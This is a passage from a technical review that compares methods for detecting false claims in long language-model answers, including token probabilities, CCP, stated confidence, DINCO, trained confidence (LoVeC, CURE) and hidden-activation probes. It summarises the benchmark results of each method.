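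One likely reason is that a single wrong detail makes a claim false, and averaging hides that detail. A claim with nine tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.85, slightly higher than the 0.83 of a claim with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Their products are 0.19 and 0.58, so only the product ranks the claim with the 0.3 token lower. Length may also be a useful warning in itself, because a longer claim contains more that can be wrong.

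### Removing doubt about wording

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three things a model can be unsure about when it writes a word. It can be unsure what to talk about next, for example whether to give a person's year of graduation or field of study. It can be unsure how to phrase something, such as whether to write "art" or "painting". And it can be unsure of the fact itself, such as whether the field was painting or sculpture. They argue that only the last kind is relevant to truth. Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to isolate it:

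CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)]

P(same meaning) is the total probability of the word the model wrote and the alternatives that mean the same thing. P(contradicting) is the total probability of the alternatives that contradict it. The formula ignores alternatives that do neither, which are about something else.

For "described", the alternatives "discovered" and "identified" keep the meaning, and "taught" would start a different claim. So CCP is 0.75 / 0.75, or 1. For "1970", the other two years contradict the year written, and "Stockholm" would give a place instead of a date. So CCP is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.4.

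A claim's score is the product of its words' scores. Suppose the only other contradicting alternative in either claim is "lichen", which had a probability of 0.1 where the model wrote "moss". Then "moss" scores 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88, and the remaining words score 1. The moss claim scores 0.88 and the prize claim 0.4, so the method separates two claims that had looked identical.

For each word, Fadeeva and colleagues substitute the most likely alternatives one at a time and use a small natural language inference model to compare each new text with the original up to that word. Function words such as "the" automatically get a score of 1. In one of their examples, a model's biography of Madonna wrongly gives her 20 Grammy awards. CCP flags this error, whereas the plain product of token probabilities flags a correct claim instead.

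CCP can't catch an error when the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. If a model gives "Copenhagen" a probability of 0.98, the claim that Velling studied there gets a CCP of at least 0.98, even though she studied in Aarhus.

CCP's exclusion of uncertainty about what to say next is also questionable. Omissions were useful evidence in Bouchard and colleagues' tests of agreement, although Fadeeva and colleagues reason that leaving a claim out doesn't make a text less factual. If a model came close to not mentioning a prize at all, it may have invented the prize, and CCP discards that clue. However, much of the uncertainty about what comes next concerns only the order of topics, which is noise. Testing a version of CCP that removed only the uncertainty about wording would show which effect is larger.

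### Biographies in four languages

Vashurin and colleagues compared token scores on claims from biographies in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They had GPT-4 list the most famous people since 1900, then had four open models write biographies of 100 people. GPT-4 extracted about 10,400 claims and labelled them. False claims made up between 17% and 21% of the total in every setting except Russian, where they made up 59%. The table shows AUROC:

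| Signal | Mistral 7B (English) | Jais 13B (English) | Jais 13B (Arabic) | Vikhr 7B (Russian) | Yi 6B (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

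CCP has the highest score in every column, though it ties with P(True) in Chinese. It leads the plain product by at least 0.08 in four of the five settings, but by only 0.03 with Jais in English, which is within the margin of error. The plain scores are weak everywhere and close to guessing in Chinese.

These results support Fadeeva and colleagues' view that wording and choice of topic add a lot of noise to raw probabilities. But they don't show that CCP is better than agreement, because Vashurin and colleagues left sampling methods out of this test. They argued that resampled texts diverge too much and miss some claims, but later work has shown that agreement methods can be used despite this.

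In tests by Jiang, Bouchard, Fan and their colleagues, agreement scored between 0.72 and 0.90 on FActScore biographies. CCP's best result in Vashurin and colleagues' test would be near the bottom of that range, but the comparison is loose because that test used more famous people and small models.

### When one model scores another's text

A much more negative result for token scores comes from Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*. They took 157 biographies by ChatGPT, along with FActScore's labels for the facts in them. GPT-4o divided the texts into units averaging 1.6 words and gave each unit a label based on those facts, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, contains 18,785 units, 15% of them false. Seventeen other models then computed the probabilities of ChatGPT's words. Llama-3-8B's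 results were:

| Score | AUROC | AUPRC (false units) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Recall is the share of false units that a score flags. The precision and recall figures are for each score's threshold that best balances the two. The first three scores flag far too many units. At its best threshold, CCP flags every unit, which gives a precision of 0.15.

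The two better scores use the context. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") multiplies each token's negative log-probability by how much the sentence's meaning changes when the token is removed. Focus counts only keywords, adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is, and treats a token as more suspect if the earlier tokens it depends on were uncertain. It finds those earlier tokens from the model's attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on each previous one.

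Yeh and colleagues conclude that detecting errors depends on context. A word's position helps explain why, since they found that only 9% of the first six words in a sentence are false, against 36% of the last six. A sentence can begin in many ways, so its opening words probably tend to have low probabilities even though they are rarely wrong.

But the test probably exaggerates the weakness of the simple scores, partly because its labels count neutral words such as "he" and "on" as true. A score that ignores such words gets many units right without separating true facts from false ones. Focus ignores them through its keyword filter. Fadeeva and colleagues' original version of CCP does so by giving function words a score of 1, but the formula that Yeh and colleagues give for CCP has no such rule.

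The bigger problem is that the models were scoring text they hadn't written. Fadeeva and colleagues had already criticized this kind of test for this reason, and Vashurin and colleagues repeated the criticism. A low probability from Llama may mean only that Llama would have phrased the sentence differently or brought up another topic. HalluEntity is therefore good evidence against using one model's raw probabilities to check another model's writing, but weaker evidence about how well a model's probabilities reveal its own errors.

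### Short answers cut into claims

Dentan and colleagues scored each model's text using that model's own token probabilities. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered about 200 factual questions in each of four languages: English, French, Spanish and German. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled every piece of every answer using the relevant Wikipedia page. The researchers kept only the answers on which the two labellers fully agreed, which left 4,873 answers and 20,751 claims.

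| Score | AUROC | Extra time, relative to generating the answers |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.77 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.75 | 22% |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.5% |
| Product of probabilities | 0.73 | 0.5% |

The simple scores do much better here than on biographies, and CCP adds only 0.04, probably mainly because the answers are short and closely tied to the question. They average about 25 tokens because the instructions asked for concise replies to a single question. The question settles the topic, so less of the answer can vary apart from the fact itself. Many pieces probably just repeat the question, and these are easy to predict and usually true. In the researchers' example, the reply to a question about the first Carolingian king is "The first Carolingian king was Clovis", and only "Clovis" counts as false. Discarding the answers on which the labellers disagreed also removed the more ambiguous cases,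 which tended to be longer.

Even so, the best score, CCP, isn't reliable enough to use alone. If it is set to wrongly flag 10% of true claims, it catches 48% of false ones. If at least 80% of its flags must be correct, it catches fewer than a quarter of false claims.

The timings also show that only the simple token-probability scores add almost no computation. Vashurin and colleagues class CCP as needing little computation, but Dentan and colleagues found that it took longer than writing the answers, because it runs the inference model on up to ten alternatives for each word. That model was also trained mainly on English, and CCP performed worse in the other three languages, especially Spanish. CCP should still take less time than measuring agreement with five fresh answers, which take about five times as long to generate as the original, before any checking begins.

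### Long answers with no choice of wording

If wording were the only problem, simple token scores should do well on long answers that allow just one wording. Amit and colleagues created SALT, a benchmark of such answers. Its six main tasks are multiplying matrices, computing Kronecker products (another matrix operation), predicting a program's output, working out which logical variables are true, writing the complement of a DNA sequence, and listing every word of a given type in a passage. Together they contain about 55,000 units that a computer can check, such as single matrix elements. The team tested more than 50 models, from very small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

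The researchers compared eight scores computed from token probabilities or entropies against several ways of asking the model for its confidence, including P(True). They matched results by model, task and prompt, which gave more than 500 pairs for each comparison. The token-based scores were significantly better than these methods at both ranking and calibration. The sum of log-probabilities was best at ranking. The highest token probability in a unit was best at calibration, but only slightly better than other token-based scores such as perplexity.

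This is the broadest evidence that token probabilities beat stated confidence, and its truth labels contain no errors. But the comparison may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage, because Amit and colleagues asked the model to rate all of an answer's units in a single prompt. A DNA answer has 97 units on average, so the model had to judge about a hundred at once.

The token scores' good calibration also depended on converting them. Many of these scores don't fall between 0 and 1, so the researchers converted them using other answers from the same model and task. The conversion that gave the best calibration replaced each score with the share of correct units among units with similar scores. This requires labelled data, and it made the ranking worse. Without any conversion, the expected calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of an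 answer to more than 0.5 near the end.

SALT tests computation far more than knowledge of the world. Multiplying two numbers wrongly is a different kind of mistake from inventing a prize, and the two may affect a model's token probabilities differently. Amit and colleagues also didn't test resampling or probes, so SALT's results can't show where token probabilities rank among all the signals.

The simple scores were still not strong even when the models had no choice of wording. The scores of correct and incorrect units overlapped heavily, and ranking the units within one answer was often little better than guessing. This is partly because the marking is strict. If a model skips one item in a list, every later item is in the wrong place and usually counts as an error, however high its score. But some of the overlap probably comes from mistakes the models made with high confidence.

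### The first token of a short answer

The best results for simple token scores come from short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) use only the first meaningful token of an answer. They take the 100 most likely candidates for that token, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

confidence = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of the 100 probabilities. The result is 1 if the model considers only one token and 0 if it finds all 100 equally likely.

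They tested this on 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The comparison was with semantic agreement, the share of ten resampled answers that have the same meaning as the original. Average AUROC scores were:

| Signal | PopQA (short answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
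| Semantic agreement, ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

First-token confidence was significantly better than semantic agreement in three of the six combinations of model and question set, so it is fair to call it "at least as good". It also needs only one answer instead of eleven. Gabriel and Wang suggest that the two signals largely measure the same thing. If a model's probability is split between several names, the token probabilities show this without the need to draw ten samples. Combining the signals raised the AUROC by only 0.02 over first-token confidence alone.

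This argument depends on the model committing to a fact in its first token. It does so when the question is who wrote *Hamlet* and the reply is a name. In a biography, the first token of a sentence is often "She", and the facts come later, mixed with decisions about topic and phrasing. Gabriel and Wang warn that their results may not carry over to long answers.

Results from Vashurin and colleagues, who scored whole outputs from question answering, translation and summarization, support this warning. For outputs of one or two characters, the product of the token probabilities had a PRR of 0.71, and a measure of how similar resampled outputs were in meaning had a PRR of 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters, the product's PRR fell to 0.26, while the similarity measure's was 0.63. The tasks differ between these groups, so length may not be the only cause. But even if token probabilities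 outperform resampling on short answers, we can't assume they will do so on a paragraph.

### Where token probabilities are worth using

For claims from long answers, the direct evidence favours agreement between answers over token probabilities, most clearly in Fan and colleagues' comparison on biographies. The main exception is Obeso and colleagues' test on LongFact, but that test scored entities rather than claims and measured agreement with semantic entropy rather than by counting supporting answers.

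Token probabilities are therefore most useful when resampling requires too much computation, for example in a service that has to check every answer as it appears. Gabriel and Wang recommend using them first, to choose which answers to check with a search or a human reviewer. For long answers, the sum of log-probabilities over a claim's content words is a sensible default, and CCP is worth the extra computation if wording varies a lot. CCP's advantage over the plain product was about twice as large on biographies as on Dentan and colleagues' concise answers.

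Dentan and colleagues argue that access to token probabilities is a smaller problem than it seems, because the company that runs a model is mainly responsible for its reliability and has all the probabilities. That doesn't help outsiders who use commercial models. SALT includes nine closed models, but Amit and colleagues don't say which of them supplied token probabilities.

The better scores also require more information from the model than the simple ones. A sum of log-probabilities needs one number per token, while the usual version of CCP needs the ten most likely alternatives at every word. Focus needs attention weights, which the fast software now commonly used to run these models doesn't keep. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their comparison for that reason.

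## The case for asking the model how sure it is

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask the model how confident it is. This works through any interface that accepts text, and the reply, such as "70%", needs no explanation. Measuring agreement between a model's answers also needs only text, but it requires generating several of them.

Supporters also argue that a model can use more of its knowledge when judging a claim than when writing it. A token probability concerns only one word at one point in a text, but a model asked whether Marta Velling studied in Copenhagen can consider the whole claim, along with anything it has learned about her birthplace, teachers and employers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites research on Gemma 3 27B in which stated confidence varied in ways that token probabilities didn't explain.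 Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something besides token probability, but this finding doesn't establish that the difference is related to whether a claim is true.

### Four ways to ask

| Variant | Prompt in outline | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| In-line | Split this answer into separate claims and write your confidence next to each one. | A list of claims with confidences |
| Post hoc | This claim comes from a passage about Marta Velling. How confident are you that it is correct? Reply with a percentage. | "85%" |
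| P(True) | Is this claim about Marta Velling correct? Reply only "Yes" or "No". | The probability of "Yes" |
| During writing | Write about Marta Velling. After each sentence, add a score from 0 (probably wrong) to 10 (very probably right). | A biography with a score after every sentence |

The in-line variant adds almost no computation because the model has to extract the claims anyway. But it was little better than guessing in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, who concluded that combining claim extraction with confidence rating makes the confidence estimates worse.

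For P(True), researchers usually read the probabilities of the two permitted replies and compute

P(True) = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, P(True) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum excludes the probability of other replies.

### When a second look beats likelihood

P(True) takes an extra query, so it is worth using only if it adds something to the token probabilities of the original answer. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, which are a much simpler case than long answers. Five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters each chose an option and then judged whether their choice was correct. The alternative signal was the summed log-probability of the chosen option's tokens, converted into a share of the total for all the options. The AUROC scores were:

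| Model (multiple-choice only) | ARC-Challenge: P(True) | ARC-Challenge: likelihood | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) wins for three of the five models. The other two models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so they probably had little knowledge to check their answers against. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, likelihood wins for every model. (The comparison is slightly loose because the two signals sometimes scored different answers.)

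Phalod suggests that a model may detect a fragile piece of reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This makes sense, because a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it when asked again. But the explanation is tentative, because the two question sets also differ in other ways. The wording of the query also mattered. Asking Qwen 1.5B to "audit" its answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

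For long answers, this suggests that P(True) should help most when the model knows something that it failed to use while writing.

### Crowded scales

In every test on long answers by Jiang et al. and Bouchard et al., stated confidence ranked claims less well than agreement did, partly because models use only a small part of the confidence scale.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer multiple-choice and mathematics questions and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common scores made up between 78% and 92% of all scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. When most answers get the same score, the score can't separate the true ones from the false ones.

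The researchers also found that a scale from 0 to 20 made confidence more informative for every model, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. When they set the minimum to 60, the models still gave values near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. This suggests that the numbers partly reflect habits of wording.

Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC in this test still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Even a few distinct confidence values can separate true claims from false ones well if the model gives the lower ones mainly to its mistakes.

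Smaller models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. Probes reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same short-answer items, so these models contain information about their errors that they don't report. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above average token-based confidence. Overconfidence was worst when the model's first-token probabilities were widely spread, which should have been a warning. Some replies also contained no confidence that a program could read.

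### Accepting whatever claim is shown

A second weakness is that putting a claim in the prompt can make the model more confident in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. A model that knows nothing about a person may give 60% confidence that they were born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that they were born in 1990.

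In one extreme short-answer example, they asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, then asked separately for its confidence in each answer from one year to ten. The correct answer was three years, but GPT-4.1 gave 100% to eight of the answers and 80% to the other two.

If suggestibility comes from ignorance, a model should accept more rival answers when it is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this by adding up a model's confidence in ten candidate answers to each question. The totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered incorrectly, and claims in biographies showed the same pattern. The totals often exceeded 1 even when the model had answered correctly, so a high total is only a rough sign of error.

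### Discounting confidence by rival claims

Their method, DINCO, uses this pattern to correct stated confidence. The model writes several distractors, which are similar claims that should be false if the original is true, and gives its confidence in each one separately. The original confidence is then divided by the total:

discounted(c) = s(c) / max(1, s(c) + Σ s(r) · u(r) · k(r))

Here s is the model's confidence, c is the original claim, and each r is a rival claim. The weight u(r) is lower for rivals that repeat one another, and the weight k(r) is the estimated probability that the rival contradicts the original claim. A small natural language inference model supplies both weights. The maximum with 1 stops the formula from raising the model's confidence in the original claim when the model assigns low confidence to every rival.

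Suppose that a model has 0.9 confidence in two claims about Velling, and that all the rivals are distinct and contradict the original:

| Claim | Confidence | Confidence in rivals | Total | Discounted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velling was a botanist | 0.9 | zoologist 0.1, chemist 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Velling studied in Copenhagen | 0.9 | Aarhus 0.8, Lund 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.38 |

The original confidences couldn't separate the claims, but the discounted ones can.

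The complete version of DINCO then averages this score with agreement across resampled answers. Its results are therefore not evidence for stated confidence alone. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report the parts separately for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore's human-labelled set:

| Signal | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Gemma-3-4B: AUROC | Gemma-3-4B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
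| P(True), discounted | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Stated percentage | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Stated percentage, discounted | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Agreement | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| DINCO, using percentages | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Discounting greatly improves calibration without labelled data. It raises AUROC, which measures ranking, in three of the four comparisons, but lowers it from 0.75 to 0.69 for Qwen's stated percentage. No version of stated confidence beats agreement, although Qwen's plain percentage comes within about 0.02. Averaging stated confidence with agreement adds only 0.01 to 0.02 over agreement alone, and DINCO roughly ties with agreement alone when it uses P(True) instead of percentages.

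Discounting works better on short answers. On TriviaQA, discounted P(True) beats agreement for all four small models in the main test, by 0.03 to 0.08. One likely reason is that a trivia question has a clear set of competing answers, which many claims in a biography lack. For example, it is hard to name the alternatives to "Kang Ji-hwan is renowned", one of the claims in this test.

The confidences can also be erratic. Qwen's biography of the actress Kalki Koechlin states that she played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. P(True) for this claim was 0.49, the weighted total was 1.48, and the discounted score was 0.33. Two of the rival claims both said that she played Chandni and differed only in that one contained stray asterisks. Qwen gave the plain version a confidence of 0.07 and the version with asterisks 1.00.

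The method is also less convenient than simply asking the model how sure it is. With five rivals for each of 25 claims, the model has to write 125 rivals and rate its confidence in 150 claims. When the researchers used only the model's text, without token probabilities, discounted confidence scored about 0.60 on the difficult short questions of SimpleQA, compared with 0.75 for agreement.

### Training a model to score its own sentences

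If a model contains information about its errors but doesn't report it, training might teach it to. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that models already have a weak confidence signal in their hidden activations, and that training makes them express it more faithfully. After this training, most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, applied this to long answers (the method's name is also written LoVeC). Their models write a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The main part of the reward is based on

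f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)

where f is the graded accuracy of the sentence and c is the stated confidence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a completely false sentence, a confidence of 0.1 gives −0.11 and a confidence of 0.9 gives −2.30, so confident errors cost far more. If 70% of a certain kind of sentence are true and the rest false, the model gets the best average reward by stating 0.7.

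The researchers tried two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several scored answers to the same prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. In DPO, the model learns to prefer a text with the graded scores over the same text with random wrong scores. The training data came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 entities that people had asked chatbots about. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing and also tested on FActScore biographies and long-form PopQA.

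The trained scores can help a reader tell true claims from false ones. In one example, a model correctly describes stiff person syndrome as a rare autoimmune disorder and gives that sentence 8 out of 10. It later writes, falsely, that doctors commonly treat the condition with antibiotics to remove a bacterial infection, and gives that sentence 2.

To compare methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues also had the trained models score fixed texts, one sentence at a time. GPT-4o graded each sentence from 0 to 10 using reference pages or search results. Because these grades aren't simply true or false, they used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

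| Signal | Llama-3-8B: WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA | Gemma-2-9B: WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Agreement (LUQ) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

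LUQ, an agreement method for long texts, beat a simpler agreement method in the same tests. Both versions of LoVeC beat LUQ in all six columns before rounding, though often by less than 0.02. Their lead over untrained confidence is much larger. LoVeC also processed the 792 test prompts in about a twentieth of the time LUQ needed, because the model writes its scores along with the answer.

On the fixed texts, a model trained only to imitate correctly scored texts ranked sentences worse than LUQ in every column.

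The skill partly carried over to short answers. On TriviaQA, LoVeC had an AUROC of 0.71 with DPO and 0.69 with GRPO, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence without training and 0.73 for agreement. A similar method trained on TriviaQA itself reached 0.86, so training on the kind of question being tested seems to matter a lot.

### Training confidence claim by claim

A score for a whole sentence can't show which part is wrong. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore trained a model to give its confidence in each claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the request, noting what it is unsure of, and then list separate claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A final prompt turns the claims above a chosen confidence into an ordinary answer.

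Training first teaches the model the format and how to write relevant, checkable claims. The model then learns better confidences through DPO, using pairs of outputs that contain the same claims but different confidences. Finally, GRPO rewards it for making true claims. Here the researchers exclude the tokens that express confidence, so that the reward doesn't directly change them.

They separated the stages because a combined reward failed. As the model's claims became more accurate, high confidence was right more often, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. The AUROC reached only 0.62, and using GRPO for confidence alone did no better. Zhang and colleagues got good results from GRPO, so it can work for confidence, but neither team tested the other's design.

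Liu and Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B on FactBench, a set of prompts from real use, and on LongFact and biographies. They labelled claims by checking them against retrieved evidence. AUROC scores were:

| Signal | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, untrained model | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.691 |
| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.693 |
| CURE | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

LitCab adjusts token probabilities using a small layer trained on labelled data. CURE beats LitCab on the first two sets but not on biographies. The researchers attribute the untrained model's good calibration on biographies to its uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That can explain its low calibration error but not its higher AUROC, since uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5. A better explanation may be that the models scored different claims, because each wrote its own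 biographies. 66% of CURE's claims were true, compared with 46% of the untrained model's. CURE may have learned to leave out the errors that are easiest to detect.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, CURE beat the untrained model on all three sets, with AUROC scores of 0.63 to 0.67 against 0.51 to 0.54.

### Does trained confidence overtake resampling?

Zhang and colleagues found that agreement does slightly better than asking the model how sure it is when both are tested on the same sentences. There is no such comparison on the same claims, since Liu and Wang didn't test agreement. CURE's 0.667 on FactBench is well below the 0.72 to 0.90 that agreement has reached on biographies in other studies. But those studies used different models, and FactBench may be harder, so the gap could shrink or disappear in a direct test. Measuring agreement on the claims that CURE produces would settle the question.

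LoVeC's narrow lead may not hold for individual claims either. Sentences often mix true and false claims, and a model can get a good correlation by giving higher confidence to sentences that are mostly right, without identifying which details are wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains confidence in individual claims, by combining the claim scores into one score for the whole response, and could be included in the same comparison.

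Even so, LoVeC is the best evidence that stated confidence can compete with agreement on long answers. It is probably the better choice for a company that trains its own models and has to score every answer, because it is much faster. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model, since training requires access to the weights. Training also requires graded examples, which agreement doesn't. Anyone who has both could instead train a probe on the model's activations.

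## The case for probes that read hidden activations

For every token it writes, a language model computes thousands of hidden numbers called activations. Supporters of probes argue that some activations carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's token probabilities and stated confidence don't reflect it. A probe is a small classifier that can learn to detect this information from labelled examples. Because the model already computes the activations as it writes, a probe can flag a doubtful date before the answer is finished.

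In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence in its short answers had an AUROC of only 0.55, while the entropy of its token probabilities scored 0.70. A probe on the first layer scored 0.62, one on a middle layer 0.84 and one on the last layer 0.81. Information about correctness therefore seems to build up as the model processes the text, and some of it seems never to reach the output.

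*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) shows that probes can predict semantic entropy from the activations behind a single answer, even before the model has written its first token. Measuring semantic entropy normally requires resampling many answers.

### From activations to a score for an entity

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe gives each token i a score

pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the token's activation vector and training sets w and b. The function σ turns a total of 2 into 0.88, 0 into 0.5 and −2 into 0.12. An entity gets the highest score among its tokens.

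Training has to deal with labels that cover more text than the error itself. Suppose that an annotator marks "in 1970" as false in Marta Velling's biography, and that the phrase has three tokens, "in", "19" and "70". The probe gives them 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. The usual training loss for a false token is −log p, which punishes low scores:

| Loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | −log 0.05 − log 0.10 − log 0.80 | 5.52 |
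| Span maximum | −log 0.80 | 0.22 |

The token-by-token loss is high because the probe gave low scores to "in" and "19", which are harmless. The span-maximum loss depends only on the highest score, so one high-scoring token is enough to flag the whole span. If the annotator had labeled the span as supported, the loss would be −log(1 − 0.80), or 1.61, and the probe could reduce it only by giving every token in the span a low score.

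Obeso and colleagues combine the two losses:

total loss = (1 − ω) · Σ aᵢ · (loss for token i) + ω · Σ (span-maximum loss for span s)

The share ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the token-by-token loss has more weight early on, when it makes learning more stable. The weight aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside labelled entities and 1 for all others. Without this weighting, the many ordinary words would dominate the loss.

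A stronger version of the probe adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights in the layers below the probe. Training adjusts these weights to make false entities easier to detect, but this also changes what the model writes. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, answers from Llama-3.1-8B with the adapters used in the main tests won only 34% of the time against the original model's. Its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 71% to 67%.

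Obeso and colleagues largely solved this by penalizing differences between the adapted model's token probabilities and the original's. The win rate rose to 53% and MMLU accuracy returned to 71%, while the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. Adapters can therefore provide most of their benefit without making answers worse, at least on this model.

### The test on long answers

To collect enough examples of false entities, Obeso and colleagues wrote LongFact++, a set of prompts about ten times as large as LongFact. Most of it consists of questions about 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. It also includes 500 biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 prompts about landmark US court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and marked it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers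 counted the last two groups as false. (The labels contain some errors.)

They trained the main probes on answers from five models and tested them on 2,000 other prompts from LongFact and LongFact++. They also used medical questions from HealthBench, which they had kept out of training. The AUROC scores for entities were:

| Signal | LongFact: Llama 8B | Llama 70B | LongFact++: Llama 8B | Llama 70B | HealthBench: Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
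|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The linear probe scores 0.09 to 0.23 higher than the best rival method. The difference is large in practice. When each method's threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of true entities in Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, the linear probe catches 65% of the false ones, the probe with adapters 72%, semantic entropy 39% and perplexity 30%.

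Probes also worked on three other models, with only 2,000 labelled training answers for each. On LongFact, linear probes scored 0.82 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.84 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-Small-24B. Probes with adapters scored 0.87, 0.89 and 0.89, respectively. Obeso and colleagues reported only probe results for these models, so the comparison with other signals is limited to the two Llama models.

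When Obeso and colleagues scored dates, people, organizations and other types of detail separately, the probe performed similarly across the types. It must therefore be separating true dates from false dates, rather than only learning which types of detail are usually false. A probe that had learned only the usual types could still do well on a mixed set of details. If models invent most of their citations, for example, it could do so by flagging every citation.

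They also tested whether asking the model would work as well. After the model wrote an answer, they asked it whether a particular sentence contained a hallucination, using only sentences whose entities were all supported or all false. Self-evaluation scored 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers and 0.81 to 0.89 on short ones. Llama 70B did better than Llama 8B.

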